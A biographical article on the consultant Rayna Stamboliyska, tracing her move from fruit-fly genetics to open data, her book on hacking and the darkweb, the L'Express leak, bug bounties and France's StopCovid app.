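# Rayna Stamboliyska: from genetics research to European cybersecurity and digital policy

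## Scientific training and the move to open data

Rayna Stamboliyska is a Paris-based consultant, author and speaker who works on cybersecurity and European Union digital policy. According to *Rayna Stamboliyska*, a profile on the website of the software company Puppet, she founded and runs the advisory firm RS Strategy, lectures at Sciences Po Paris, and sits as an independent expert on a working group of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. She started out in genetics and bioinformatics, the use of computing and statistics to study biological data. She wrote most of the biographies of her in circulation, so many of the job titles and dates below come from her own account.

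### Genetics in Munich

It is unclear whether she completed a doctorate. The speaker's notice for her 2017 talk at RMLL, a French free-software conference (*La face cachée d'Internet*), describes her as turning to internet governance "après une thèse" in genetics and bioinformatics. In French that phrase usually implies a finished doctorate, without quite stating it. An undated author page, Open Knowledge Foundation's *Rayna Stamboliyska*, credits her with a PhD in genetics and informatics and a bachelor's degree in property law. Neither source gives a university, a year or a thesis title. The library of LMU Munich lists two publications under her name, both journal papers from 2011. They are good evidence that she did genetics research there, but they don't show whether she earned a degree.

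The earlier paper, *Population transcriptomics of Drosophila melanogaster females* (Müller, Hutter and colleagues, 2011), compared gene activity in female fruit flies from 16 strains, eight from sub-Saharan Africa, where the species probably originated, and eight from Europe. Stamboliyska was the third of six authors. The team used microarrays, slides carrying thousands of short DNA probes that measure how much RNA each gene is producing. Gene activity differed little among flies from the same continent, but 569 genes differed significantly between continents, including an insecticide-resistance gene that was more active in the European flies. The team set its false discovery rate at 5 per cent, so about 28 of the 569 differences would be expected to be flukes.

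A few months later she published a short commentary with John Parsch, another author of the fly study. *Dissecting gene expression in mosquito* (Stamboliyska and Parsch, 2011) discussed another group's atlas of gene activity in *Anopheles gambiae*, the main carrier of human malaria. Only the females bite, so differences between the sexes matter for controlling the disease. The atlas covered more than 7,000 genes, and even outside the reproductive organs, 10 to 25 per cent of genes differed in activity between males and females. In the head, genes more active in females outnumbered those more active in males, and they included genes for the odour receptors that probably help females find people to bite.

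The commentary ends with the database, which Stamboliyska and Parsch expected to become a standard resource. They noted that researchers could look up a single gene or download the contents in batches. A similar atlas already existed for the fruit fly, so biologists could compare two insects whose lineages split 250 million years ago. Much the same difference between single lookups and batch downloads later arose with the Bulgarian court records.

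In *За мен* ("About me"), an older version of the biography on her personal blog, Stamboliyska writes that she co-founded and managed Bioinfo-fr.net alongside her research. She calls it the only French-language resource of its kind. *Catégorie : Bioinformatique*, by the site's own writers, describes it more modestly as a collaborative blog that helped two French bioinformatics associations start a quarterly newsletter in 2012.

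Stamboliyska's last academic post focused more on teaching than on fly research. In *Me, myself and I*, the later version of her blog biography, she gives her title as lead research fellow for Les Savanturiers, a programme at Paris Descartes University. In *Advisory Board Member*, written when she joined an open-education group, she describes how the programme sent master's students and doctoral candidates into several Paris primary schools to develop research projects with children aged ten to twelve. In 2013 she also organised NightScience, a one-day conference on teaching followed by a two-day hackathon where participants built teaching tools. She left academia in February 2014.

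### Open data, tried on Bulgarian court records

Open data is data published in a form that software can read and under terms that let anyone reuse it. Data that meets only one of these conditions is not open, such as a copyright-free scanned page that software can barely read or a tidy spreadsheet whose terms forbid republishing.

Free software is software that users may run, study, change and share. "Free" refers to these freedoms, not the price, and "open source" means nearly the same thing. Free software and open data depend on each other in practice. If a ministry publishes its figures in a file that only one company's program can open, readers need that program before they can reuse the figures.

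In August 2012, Stamboliyska wrote *Bulgaria* (2012) for Global Voices, an international site whose contributors relay blogs and citizen media. She reported that the Bulgarian section of the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for open data, had released as open data 580,049 court decisions and 607,656 further documents, including the courts' written reasons. Anyone could already consult the records in the courts, and the Ministry of Justice had put some of them on its website, but they were disorganised, a "paper glut" in her words. The section therefore split the release into raw material and metadata (information describing each document) and made both ready for data mining.

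Releasing the public judgments as open data added little for someone who wanted a single judgment, but it made them easier to analyse together. For example, finding out whether courts in Sofia take longer than courts in Varna over the same kind of claim requires all the judgments, each labelled with its court and some dates. At a minute per document, a person reading eight hours a day would need about ten years to get through the release. A program can do the count very quickly, and anyone who doubts the result can run it again.

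In July of the same year, Bulgaria's Supreme Judicial Council had dismissed Judge Todorova, the head of a powerful union, which gave people reason to want that kind of overview. Critics saw the dismissal as political revenge. Stamboliyska covered it too, in a post listed in Global Voices' *Latest posts by Rayna St*. Her report on the court records was only a few sentences long. It did not give the terms of reuse, which are half of the definition of open data, or describe any completed analysis of the files. The report is a good example of what bulk publication makes possible, but weaker evidence that publishing these records led to anything.

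The main objection is privacy, because court files record debts, divorces and convictions. While a file sits in a courthouse, a stranger has to know where it is and go there to read it, and that inconvenience protects people. A bulk download removes that protection for everyone in the files at once. Anyone can then match the names against other lists, and nobody can recall the copies.

A Bulgarian case shows how slow the remedy can be, although the data was published by a political party, not a court. In August 2022 the party Vazrazhdane put nearly 1,000 personal identification numbers online in a document hundreds of pages long. The national data protection commission did not penalise the party, and some of the citizens affected went to court. According to the Access to Information Programme (2025), a Bulgarian organisation that follows such disputes, a Sofia court allowed their case to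 proceed only on 26 February 2025, two and a half years after the numbers were published.

The usual reply is to delete the personal data first, as Bulgaria's Supreme Court of Cassation does. According to the European e-Justice Portal, the EU's guide to national justice systems, the court's website has the full text of decisions since October 2008, with personal data removed. But visitors can also search the site by the parties' names, and the results page links to the cleaned text. Someone who knows a neighbour's name can therefore still find the neighbour's case. The deletion only stops people from getting a name from the text.

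A bulk file without names would protect the neighbour better than that search page does, as long as the metadata left the names out too. Stamboliyska did not report whether the 2012 release met that condition. Anyone cleaning over a million documents will miss some names, and in a small town the facts of a case may identify someone without a name. The reply therefore works only for a carefully cleaned release, not for bulk release in general.

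Court records are an unusually hard case, and much government data is not about individuals. In July 2012 Stamboliyska reported that the Bulgarian finance ministry had begun publishing details of its budget spending every day. The state now runs a portal with thousands of datasets from ministries, municipalities and other public bodies, in reusable formats, as described in data.europa.eu's *Bulgaria's open data portal*.

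### Free software, reporting and OpenMENA

She did her free-software work as a volunteer in the French-speaking community. She moderated LinuxFr.org, a large French-language site for free-software news, and served on the board of April, an association founded in 1996. In *Promoting and Protecting Free Software*, April describes itself as the main French advocate of free software and open standards. The RMLL notice calls her a former board member but gives no dates. In its annual report for 2012, April (2013) counted 5,003 members and named fifteen people on the board at the end of that year. She is not among them, so her term must have fallen earlier, or between then and the summer of 2017.

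Beyond data, she covered the Bulgarian protests of November 2012, which became known as the Tomato Revolution, and the rift in Egypt ahead of that winter's constitutional referendum. On her Global Voices profile page, *rayna st*, she lists a past role as editor of the site's Bulgarian edition and columns for Al-Jazeera English, Jadaliyya and Nature Middle East.

In a 2012 post, Stamboliyska described a system the Danish Refugee Council had set up so that Somalis in a conflict zone could send text messages about the aid it provided. She relayed an account by the blogger Anahi Ayala Iacucci, who called it the first humanitarian "customer calling center" and dated its start to September 2011. Where aid workers cannot travel freely, text messages let recipients report that a delivery never came, though the system leaves out people who have no phone or would rather not give an aid agency their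 number. In another piece, Stamboliyska argued that any effective approach to poverty includes opening the data of public administrations, yet administrations rarely release it.

She tried to act on this by launching OpenMENA in early 2014, an initiative to promote open knowledge in the Middle East and North Africa (MENA). Sources describe it differently. Her biography calls it the region's first consultancy for research and services around open knowledge. *Middle East and North Africa*, a notice from Tactical Tech, a non-profit that works on technology and activism, describes it as a work group within the Open Knowledge Foundation's network. In *Shuttleworth Foundation Flash Grant for Furthering Open Knowledge*, a post announcing a small award for new open-knowledge projects, Stamboliyska treats it as a project of RS Strategy. These descriptions could all be true. RS Strategy existed by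 December 2013, when the organisers of a debate billed her as its founder, so it overlapped with her last months in academia.

OpenMENA's blog discussed Qatar's draft open data policy in a post that the Open Knowledge Foundation republished. Around the same time, Stamboliyska was setting up two projects of her own to bring alternative teaching methods to Egypt and Tunisia, and looking for ways to do something similar in Mali with a partner agency. She described all of these efforts as under way, but evidence of their results is harder to find.

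The region was a difficult place for open data. State of Open Data's *Middle East and North Africa*, an outside survey, found uneven progress, scattered initiatives and a shortage of data. Governments often did not collect data, or published it once and never updated it. A network like OpenMENA could help connect the scattered initiatives, but no licence or file format could make up for data that had never been collected.

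Stamboliyska had covered a related problem in a Nature Middle East article about a UNESCO report on computers in education in Egypt, Jordan, Oman, Palestine and Qatar. Egyptian primary schools averaged 120 pupils per computer and 441 per internet-connected computer, while the other four countries averaged between seven and 19 pupils per computer. She also quoted Karim Kasim, a coordinator at an Egyptian technology fund, who thought the country had concentrated on equipping schools and put too little effort into the people who would use the equipment.

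She was angrier in an opinion piece on Nile University, a private research university important to Egypt's hopes for science. After the revolution, the government doubled the science budget to 0.4 per cent of national income, with a target of 2 per cent by 2015. In the same year, it reassigned the university's land and buildings to a new institution, Zewail City. Researchers lost their laboratories, and about 60 students and professors staged a sit-in. The piece is openly partisan and gives Zewail City's side only one sentence, about a merger. She argued more broadly that schools should teach people how to think rather than what to think, and that new money and buildings would not achieve this.

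After returning to France, she founded and edited Désidédata, an online magazine about data and its effects on society, originally called Data Colada. She describes it as the only French-language publication on the subject, a claim that is hard to check. She also co-wrote *Practical D3.js*, a manual for a free programming library that draws charts in a web browser. Her blog biography gives the title as *Data visualisation with D3.js*. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, has listed her as a registered trainer in open innovation for the public sector. The ODI's *Rayna Stamboliyska* describes her as "a trained scientist".

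### From biology to data policy

Stamboliyska has written about her scientific training in a blog post on taking an online course in information graphics. She called herself "a hardcore scientist" and admitted that most of her peers dismissed infographics as "fancy, glossy and stupid", preferring dry facts that supposedly needed no visual aid. She had come to disagree. She wrote that World Bank tables put most people off, herself included, but she thought scientists get over it more easily because so much of their job is "crunching raw boring stuff to make sense of it".

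In October 2013 she gave a closing keynote on the disagreement at the Open World Forum in Paris. She argued that the context, the interpretation and even the choice of what to count depend on who runs the analysis. The fruit-fly study illustrates this, though she did not use it as an example. It listed the 569 genes that passed a 5 per cent threshold, and a looser threshold would have given a longer list from the same flies. Similarly, a count of slow court cases would depend on when the analyst considers a case to have ended.

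After leaving academia, she applied the point to openness as well. In her piece for the open-education group, she wrote that putting information online is "a means, not an aim" and does no social good until people care enough to use it.

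## The book "La face cachée d'Internet" and her security journalism

On 30 May 2017 Larousse, a French publisher of dictionaries and encyclopedias, published Stamboliyska's *La face cachée d'Internet* ("The hidden face of the internet"), which explains hacking, leaks and the darkweb to people with no technical training. The network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer wrote the foreword. According to her own biography, *Me, myself and I*, the book won the general-public book prize at the International Cybersecurity Forum in January 2018.

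The French defence ministry's library catalogue lists the first edition at 351 pages and the 2019 reissue at 435. The reissue was smaller, 19 centimetres tall instead of 24, so the page counts don't show how much text she added, if any.

### Myths, attacks and hackers

In *Revue de livre : La face cachée d'Internet, de Rayna Stamboliyska*, the pseudonymous reviewer lasher (2017) went through the book chapter by chapter. The book opens with myths about who invented the internet, whether it was designed to survive nuclear strikes, and whether seven keys control it. The story of the keys has some basis in fact. Trusted volunteers hold keys for ceremonies that protect the digital signatures on the domain name system, which translates names like larousse.fr into numerical addresses. The signatures let a computer check that an address is genuine, but nobody can use the keys to switch the internet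 off.

The first chapter is about attacks and trust, and one of its themes is that everyone is vulnerable. It distinguishes terms that news reports often confuse. For example, a flaw in how a photo viewer handles very large files is a vulnerability if an attacker can use it. A photo built to trigger the flaw and take over the computer is an exploit. A flaw that the program's maker doesn't yet know about is a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Once a fix is out, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but it still endangers everyone who hasn't installed the update.

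Many attacks need no such flaw, because a person can hand over a password. The book covers these attacks too, under the old joke about problems "between the chair and the keyboard". It also introduces two methods security engineers use to think about risk. STRIDE sorts threats into six kinds, such as impersonating a user or taking a service offline, and DREAD scores how serious each one is.

The chapter then turns to governments, which both protect people from attacks and spy on them. It covers Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance and the powers the United States built up after 11 September 2001. As lasher notes, it also describes how Barack Obama's position changed between his campaign and his presidency.

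In the second chapter, Stamboliyska contrasts the popular meaning of "hacker", someone who breaks into computers, with the original one, someone who enjoys figuring out how a system works and making it do new things. The group Anonymous shows how easily trolling (provoking people online to get a reaction) can turn into hacktivism (hacking for a political cause). It became widely known for its attacks on the Church of Scientology and later on the American film and music industry associations.

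The chapter acknowledges that some of these actions were illegal even though many people thought them right. Their approval is a weak defence of one common tactic, flooding a website with traffic until it stops working, because the same tactic can silence a newspaper or a charity and the people who use it are accountable to nobody.

The rest of the chapter is about whistleblowers, and WikiLeaks in particular. Stamboliyska asks whether whistleblowers have become a new generation of journalists, a question for which she interviewed the journalists Maxime Vaudano of *Le Monde* and Olivier Tesquet of *Télérama*. Her two main cases are WikiLeaks' releases of emails from Turkey's ruling party and from the Democratic National Committee in the United States. Reporters normally select from such an archive and leave out bystanders' private details. Publishing the whole archive exposes those details.

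The reviewer lasher praised her for setting out the evidence on Russia's part in the 2016 American election and how credible each piece was. The reviewer joked about being convinced of Russia's innocence on one page and its guilt on the next, before concluding that nothing was certain. That caution was reasonable in early 2017, before American prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking in July 2018. The cover of the 2017 edition included the question of whether the hackers who targeted Hillary Clinton's messages were Russian, which Larousse left off the 2019 reissue.

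### Tor and the darkweb

The third chapter distinguishes the deep web, darknets and the darkweb. In common usage, the deep web is everything online that search engines don't index, such as webmail and bank statements. A darknet is a network that runs on top of the internet and requires special software, such as Tor. The darkweb consists of the websites reachable only through such networks. It is a very small part of the deep web, although news reports often treat them as the same. Network engineers also use "darknet" for a block of unused internet addresses that they watch for suspicious traffic.

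Tor hides a user by splitting the information about who is talking to whom across three relays, which are computers that volunteers run around the world. The user's software picks the relays and wraps the request in three layers of encryption. The first relay receives the user's internet address, but removing the outer layer reveals only which relay comes next. The middle relay removes the second layer and has only the addresses of the relays on either side of it. The last relay removes the final layer and passes the request to the website, without receiving the user's address. A darkweb site also uses relays of its own, so its visitors can't see where it is. The layers explain the onion in Tor's original name, "the onion router", and in Stamboliyska's section title, "Voyage en terre d'oignons" ("Journey to the land of onions").

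This gives anonymity, which is different from security. Someone who logs in to a personal account through Tor tells the website who they are. If the connection to the site isn't itself encrypted, whoever runs the last relay can read it. A malicious file can infect a Tor user's computer like any other, and may then reveal its real address. The book describes several users who gave themselves away, and according to lasher it argues that competent investigators can often trace careless users fairly easily.

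Anonymity also protects swindlers from their customers. The book covers the real trade in drugs, weapons and child abuse images, using the early drug market Silk Road as an example, but it also describes frauds such as sites offering hitmen for hire. A buyer who pays an anonymous seller can't easily sue or go to the police, so darkweb markets depend heavily on sellers' reputations.

Stamboliyska doesn't deny that criminals use Tor, though a book that makes it less frightening is open to the obvious objection that it makes light of their crimes. Her publisher's blurb mentions drug sales and political dissidents in the same sentence. The harder problem is that Tor can't protect dissidents while exposing drug dealers, because it would have to identify both to tell them apart. Whether the protection is worth the harm depends on how many people of each kind use Tor and how much they gain from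 it, and a list of examples can't settle that. The French radio programme CPU interviewed her about the darknet that September. *Rayna Stamboliyska, experte en gestion des risques et des crises* (2017), the notice for the interview, explains that the programme chose to discuss the effects on society and leave the technology for another time.

### Open code and electronic voting

The first chapter also contains an argument about free software, the cause she had worked for as a volunteer. She holds that open code helps people trust a device, but that it can't make electronic voting trustworthy. Set out in steps, and with the reasons that French free-software campaigners usually give, the argument runs as follows:

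1. People have good reason to trust software only if someone independent of its maker can check what it does.
2. Secret code makes that check difficult. Volkswagen's engine software recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test and cut pollution only for the test.
3. Open code lets outsiders look for such tricks, so it gives people a better reason to trust the device.
4. An election requires more than this. Every voter, including those who can't program, should be able to check that the count is honest, and nobody should be able to find out how anyone else voted.
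5. Open code doesn't meet that requirement. Most voters can't read it, and reading it doesn't prove that the voting machine is running it.

The last two steps come from campaigners she knew. The association April, on whose board she had sat, makes both points about open code in its *Position on electronic voting* (2008). For the book, she also interviewed Benoît Sibaud, a free-software activist who had given a talk on electronic voting. Sibaud (2011) said in *Conférence « Vote électronique »* that a vote should be secret, verifiable and explainable to everyone, and that no known digital system met all three requirements. A public table of who voted for whom, for example, would be easy to check and explain, but would let people buy votes or put pressure on voters.

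Volkswagen is an awkward example for the third step, because researchers uncovered the fraud by measuring exhaust on the road, without access to the code. But this strengthens the voting half of the argument, since anyone with the right equipment can retest a car, while a secret ballot leaves no list of voters' choices to compare with the machine's total.

The best objection is that voters can check an electronic election without reading any code. Véronique Cortier and Pierrick Gaudry, researchers who helped create the open-source voting software Belenios, explained how at a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission d'enquête concernant l'organisation des élections en France* (2025). In the 2022 legislative elections, French citizens living abroad could vote online. Each received a numbered receipt and could look for the number in a published list of ballots.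 As outside checkers, Cortier and Gaudry verified that the announced results matched the encrypted ballots they had received. Online voting had replaced voting by post, where voters can't be sure that their ballot arrives or that nobody opens or swaps it on the way. Cortier argued that electronic voting is no worse than voting by post.

However, these checks start only once the ballot has left the voter's computer. Cortier told the inquiry that they had assumed the computer was free of malware. A virus could show the voter one name and send another, and the receipt would then confirm that the wrong vote had arrived. Switzerland deals with this by posting voters a sheet with a code for each candidate. After the vote, the voting site must show the code for the chosen candidate, which a virus can't look up because the codes are on paper. Cortier said that such methods are expensive or require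 more of the voter.

*Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*, a January 2026 Princeton CITP statement by 21 computer scientists, describes a further problem. The scientists expect very few voters to run the extra checks. A voter who does catch the system cheating can't prove it, and officials can't cancel an election just because a handful of people say their votes were changed, so the other votes could still be stolen.

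Cortier herself said that no electronic system is as secure as the ballot box used for major French elections, and she saw no reason to have voting machines in French polling stations. After the 2022 online vote, three of the eleven overseas constituencies had to vote again in 2023, at least two of them because many voters never received their codes by text message.

Polling-station machines also have a poor record. Sibaud (2026), commenting on an article by the news site Mediapart, cited a report on France's 2024 European and legislative elections. Differences between the number of votes and signatures on the register were on average 3.5 to 4.5 times as common with voting computers as without them. He argued that anyone who can read and add up can follow a paper count.

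The book's claim is therefore convincing for voters who can get to a polling station. In lasher's summary, though, the book calls electronic voting an aberration in itself, which goes too far for voters abroad, whose alternative may be an unreliable postal service. April uses electronic voting for some internal decisions, where secrecy doesn't matter and members would accept a show of hands.

### How reviewers received the book

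The detailed reviews were favourable, but they came from people close to Stamboliyska. Bortzmeyer (2017) reviewed the book on his blog on 28 June. He thought the cover was a little flashy and warned that it might make people expect another sensational book about cybercriminals. He found no errors in the text and praised her for being clear without being vague. He argued that books for the general public need more rigour than specialist ones because their readers can't correct the mistakes. He disclosed that he had written the foreword and received a free copy, and said he was "not neutral".

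His main reservation was that general readers would have to work to follow the book's many characters and twists, especially in the part on WikiLeaks, though he didn't mind asking readers to make an effort. He noted that the book numbered its footnotes and bibliography references separately, which he would have expected more in an academic work. He also said there were two mistakes in the computer code printed on the cover, but left them for programmers to identify.

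Two months later, lasher reviewed the book on LinuxFr.org, the free-software news site where Stamboliyska had been a moderator. The reviewer mentioned her contributions there, and Sibaud, one of the book's interviewees, helped edit the review. lasher thought some technical passages would be too dense for beginners, but that readers could skip them and still follow the book. The reviewer liked the light style and thorough sourcing, and recommended the book even to the site's technical readers for its accounts of recent affairs.

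Both reviewers knew the subject well, which gives some reason to trust their judgement that the book was accurate. They were less able to judge whether it worked for its intended readers, who knew far less. The forum's prize is better evidence of that, although few people at a cybersecurity event are beginners. On 20 June, Framablog, the blog of a French free-software association, published an interview with her about how she made the book.

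### Insecure products and the L'Express leak

That summer she gave a talk based on the book at RMLL. In the abstract, she blamed insecure connected products on companies that set unrealistic release dates, let quality control weaken and sacrifice security to profits they only hope for. She called the results "The Internet of Ransomware Things", a play on "Internet of Things", the usual term for everyday objects connected to the internet. One of her examples was a connected sex toy, and she asked whether taking control of one without permission is comparable to sexual assault.

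Other specialists were making similar complaints. In AFP's *Watch out in a world of connected objects, cyber specialists warn* (2017), some said that security had fallen behind in the rush to get new technology into people's homes. One of them, Billois, added that consumers had no way of knowing whether a connected object was secure, because there was no label. This helps explain the behaviour Stamboliyska described. If buyers can't recognise the safer product, its maker pays for extra testing and gains few sales from it, while a competitor who skips the testing reaches the shops first.

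She spent the following year testing devices herself, beginning with sex toys and moving towards medical equipment. In *Io(M)T Security*, a 2018 conference abstract, she listed the difficulties of buying the devices, producing reproducible data, collecting useful logs and getting companies to fix what she found. Her solutions all used free software, and some also used open hardware. She also wrote that a fridge, an insulin pump and a pacemaker "all share the same challenges". That is a fair description of how they become insecure, but the consequences differ, since a faulty security update that might spoil food in a fridge could kill a patient with a pacemaker.

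By then she was also writing a cybersecurity column for the technology news site ZDNet.fr, called "50 nuances d'Internet" ("50 shades of the Internet"). The title echoes that of a section in her book, "50 nuances de hackers". Her biography also lists work for Ars Technica, the maker-culture site Makery and the French security magazine *MISC*.

The same biography says that she and the security editor Zack Whittaker broke the story of a large data leak at the French news magazine *L'Express* in early March 2018. ZDNet published it on 1 March, the date shown in Cyware's *French news site L'Express exposed reader data online, weeks before GDPR deadline* (2018). The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applied from that May. InfoWatch's summary of ZDNet's report, *French news site L'Express exposed reader data online*, names neither journalist, so her part in the story rests on her own account.

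The magazine had left a database of about 60 gigabytes online without a password, so anyone who found the server could download everything. The database held data on more than 693,000 readers, including names, email addresses, profile photos, job titles and information about what they read on the site. It contained no passwords or bank details.

Mickey Dimov, a recent high-school graduate in Florida who worked in security, came across the open database by chance. He contacted the magazine through an intermediary in January, heard nothing and went to ZDNet. The database stayed open for a month after the first warning, and in that time criminals tried to hold the data to ransom, perhaps more than a dozen times. Dimov copied the tables and restored them after the attacks so that nothing was lost. This protected the readers' data but meant altering a system without its owner's permission, the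 sort of legal grey area the book discusses in its chapter on hackers.

When ZDNet got through to the editor-in-chief, Emma Defaud, she confirmed the leak, said the magazine had fixed it and thanked the site for the report. In a later email she described *L'Express* as the victim of an "unauthorised intrusion" and played down the damage. She wrote that the server was inactive and that the data was old, from accounts readers had created in 2016 on a service that no longer existed. But ZDNet found an entry dated 20 February 2018, and the service's address still led to a working sign-up page. French law also required companies to delete or anonymise personal data from services they had closed. ZDNet asked why *L'Express* had kept the data and received no reply.

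## Company security posts and the bug bounty model

Stamboliyska also worked for the companies Bity, Oodrive and YesWeHack. In *Me, myself and I* she gives her title at each but no dates. Oodrive came before YesWeHack, and she doesn't say where Bity falls in the order.

Stamboliyska was director of digital strategy and development at Bity, a Swiss cryptocurrency exchange where customers swap ordinary money for currencies such as bitcoin. She doesn't list her duties, but someone with that title usually decides which online products a company should build and which partners it needs. One question for such a firm was how closely to work with banks. In *Crypto-finance beyond the 'boom'*, Bity's co-founder, Roussel, wanted traditional finance to respect the field's core values, such as decentralisation, as it entered the field. Stamboliyska also partnered with IBM to create an online course for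 companies about blockchain, the shared ledger that records bitcoin payments.

Stamboliyska was deputy group chief information security officer and data protection officer at Oodrive, a French cloud company that stores, shares and backs up sensitive documents for businesses. A chief information security officer decides how a company protects its systems, such as who may open which files and how quickly staff must install updates. A data protection officer checks whether the company's use of personal data complies with the GDPR and advises staff on the regulation.

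*Oodrive* (Coste, 2024) describes how the company's data protection officer asked each department head to suggest an employee as a "privacy champion". Two lawyers trained the champions for half a day and finished with a 20-question quiz. The champions then answered colleagues' questions and kept a register of how their department used personal data. The article names François-Xavier Vincent, not Stamboliyska, as both security chief and data protection officer. Although dated 2024, it treats the GDPR as new, so it may describe a time before she held the title. Her own biography is the only evidence that she did.

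The two jobs can conflict. A security team may want to keep a year of employees' login records to trace an intruder, while a data protection officer has to ask whether the company needs so much information about its staff. The GDPR lets a data protection officer hold another post only if the two don't conflict.

On 19 February 2021, Stamboliyska was vice-president for governance and public affairs at YesWeHack, a French bug bounty company, according to *W4C 4th Masterclass with Rayna Stamboliyska* (2021), a notice from Women4Cyber, a foundation that supports women in cybersecurity. In her notes for that talk, *Build a career in cybersecurity* (2021), she wrote that she built "bridges between ethical hackers and policy-makers". Much of the job was seeking legal clarity for people who report vulnerabilities in good faith. She argued that they hesitate to come forward without it.

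French law gave them some reason to hesitate. Knowingly entering a computer system without permission is an offence even if the intruder means well. Since 2016, people acting in good faith have been able to report flaws to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which keeps their names confidential and doesn't have to alert prosecutors. But the affected company can still file a complaint.

### How a bug bounty works

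When Mickey Dimov warned *L'Express* about its open database, the magazine didn't reply. A vulnerability disclosure policy is supposed to prevent this by stating where outsiders can send a report, what testing the organisation allows and how it will respond. These policies usually don't offer payment, while a bug bounty pays outside researchers for each valid vulnerability they report.

Both normally rely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes it only after an agreed time. The delay protects users while the organisation prepares a fix, and the prospect of publication gives the organisation a reason to hurry.

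Many organisations pay a platform to host and manage their bounties. *Hackers’ Self-Selection in Crowdsourced Bug Bounty Programs* (2020) gives HackerOne, Bugcrowd and YesWeHack as examples. A programme begins with its scope, the list of systems that researchers may test. Suppose a city puts its parking app in scope, but not the website of the company that handles the payments. A researcher who attacks the payment site does so without permission and won't earn a reward.

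The rules then set out what researchers may do. YesWeHack runs a bounty on its own platform and bans denial-of-service attacks, the flooding tactic common among hacktivists. DINUM, the French government's digital agency, requires researchers to avoid damaging its systems, keep data confidential and be independent of the project. These rules are also the researcher's main legal protection, because the owner has agreed to the testing in advance, and a researcher who breaks them risks losing that protection.

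A researcher might then notice that changing one digit in a web address brings up another driver's parking history. In the report, the researcher explains how to repeat this, what an attacker could do with it and how the city might fix it. One or two records are enough to prove the flaw exists, and downloading thousands would itself be a data leak.

The report then goes to triage, where someone at the platform or the city repeats the researcher's steps, checks that the flaw is in scope and new, and grades its severity. DINUM pays only the first person to report a flaw, so a second researcher may do the same work without being paid.

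The grade determines the payment. YesWeHack pays from €50 for a minor flaw in its own systems to €15,000 for a critical one. DINUM has raised its maximum from €8,000 to €20,000 for Tchap, the government's messaging service, and from €20,000 to €30,000 for FranceConnect, which people use to log in to public services. DINUM is mainly looking for flaws that leak data or let someone impersonate another user.

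Finally, the organisation has to fix the flaw, which is often the slow part. The European Commission (2022) put €200,000 into bounties on open-source software used by public services. It offered awards of up to €5,000, with a 20 per cent bonus for researchers who also supplied a code fix.

For a penetration test, the organisation hires a small team for a fixed fee and period to work through an agreed list and report on all of it, including the parts where it found nothing. A bounty can run for years and attract far more people, but they choose where to look. If nobody reports a flaw in the parking app's refund form, the form may be secure, or it may have been too dull for anyone to test. It therefore makes sense to start with a penetration test, so that the bounty doesn't pay outsiders for flaws that a routine check would have caught. YesWeHack now sells both. Its company page, *Yes We Are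 Hackers*, advertises penetration tests in which AI agents look for ways to attack a system and deliver results the same day.

### The StopCovid programme

StopCovid was France's first contact-tracing app for the coronavirus. It used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, so it could warn people who had been close to someone who later tested positive. Inria, the national computing research institute, led the project, and ANSSI advised it to run a bug bounty.

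ANSSI (2020) announced on 26 May that about 20 experts from across Europe would start the bug bounty the next day, and that anyone registered with YesWeHack could join from 2 June. Its director, Guillaume Poupard, presented the bounty as one of several safeguards, along with help on secure design, an audit by the agency's experts and publication of the code. The companies and researchers building the app worked without pay, so YesWeHack (2020) agreed to pay the rewards itself.

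The private phase was slightly larger than planned, with 35 selected researchers taking part. In a week, they reported five minor to moderate vulnerabilities and two faults in how the app worked, according to PortSwigger's *YesWeHack will pay up to $2,240 per flaw in app developers built* (2020). When the programme opened to the public, it offered up to €2,000 for a critical flaw, up to €750 for a serious one and a special-edition T-shirt for anything less. If the private phase used the same scale, its researchers earned no money.

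The testers found nothing serious, which is mildly reassuring, especially after ANSSI's audits. But ANSSI had promised more than that, saying the bounty would guarantee "optimal" reliability, which no search for flaws can do. The bounty also came too late to inform the politicians, who considered the app on 27 May, the day testing began.

The Women's Media Center, an American organisation that helps journalists find women experts, lists two 2020 articles on StopCovid among Stamboliyska's media appearances. One, in POLITICO Europe, was about the bug bounty, and the other, in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, about what to learn from the French app. The list gives only their titles, which don't show her view of the app's design.

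That design was the most controversial part of the project. StopCovid used a protocol called ROBERT, in which a central server gave each phone its pseudonyms (temporary codes that stood in for the user's identity) and determined who had been exposed. In Apple and Google's system, each phone checked for exposure itself. In late April, 471 French cryptography and security researchers signed a letter urging the government to reduce the project's privacy risks.

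Weine and Lipp (2020) argued against the central server in *Why StopCOVID Fails as a Privacy-Preserving Design*, a blog post written with the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi. Under the ROBERT specification, the central authority wasn't supposed to be able to learn who the users were. But every phone contacted the server at least once a day, each time revealing its internet address. The server also held a permanent identifier for each user and a record of whether that user was at risk. Anyone who controlled the server for a working day could therefore match the addresses to the records of nearly all users. A state can ask a telecoms company who uses an address, though many mobile phones may share one.

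The ROBERT team had already answered this criticism. Its members said that central control stopped people from looking up someone else's exposure status and meant the app didn't have to publish infected users' pseudonyms, which other users might try to trace to a person. They suggested that proxies, intermediary computers that hide a phone's address, could reduce the remaining risk. They had assumed that the server's operator would follow the protocol, even if curious about the data, and said it wasn't their job as privacy researchers to judge that assumption. Weine and Lipp replied that designers are responsible for the assumptions they choose.

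The disagreement is largely about whom users should have to trust. A central server protects them better from nosy neighbours but less well from the state than a decentralised system does. Publishing the server's code doesn't settle the disagreement, because outsiders can't confirm that the server is running the published version, as with a voting machine.

A bug bounty couldn't settle the dispute over the central design either. Bounties pay for reports of software behaving in ways its designers didn't intend, but this server was working as designed, so a researcher who reported the problem would have been asking for a different app. That decision was up to politicians, and ministers defended the central design, saying that the app wasn't meant to monitor people and that users chose whether to share their information. According to Privacy International's *France chooses centralised app design*,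 the French data protection regulator tentatively approved it.

The testers also could not show whether the app would be useful. People downloaded it 1.9 million times in its first three weeks, but only 68 users entered a positive test and the app alerted 14 people, according to Privacy International's *French contact tracing app alerts 14 people in first three weeks*. About 460,000 people had uninstalled it. Cédric O, the junior minister for digital affairs, blamed declining concern about the epidemic.

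### New rules on vulnerabilities

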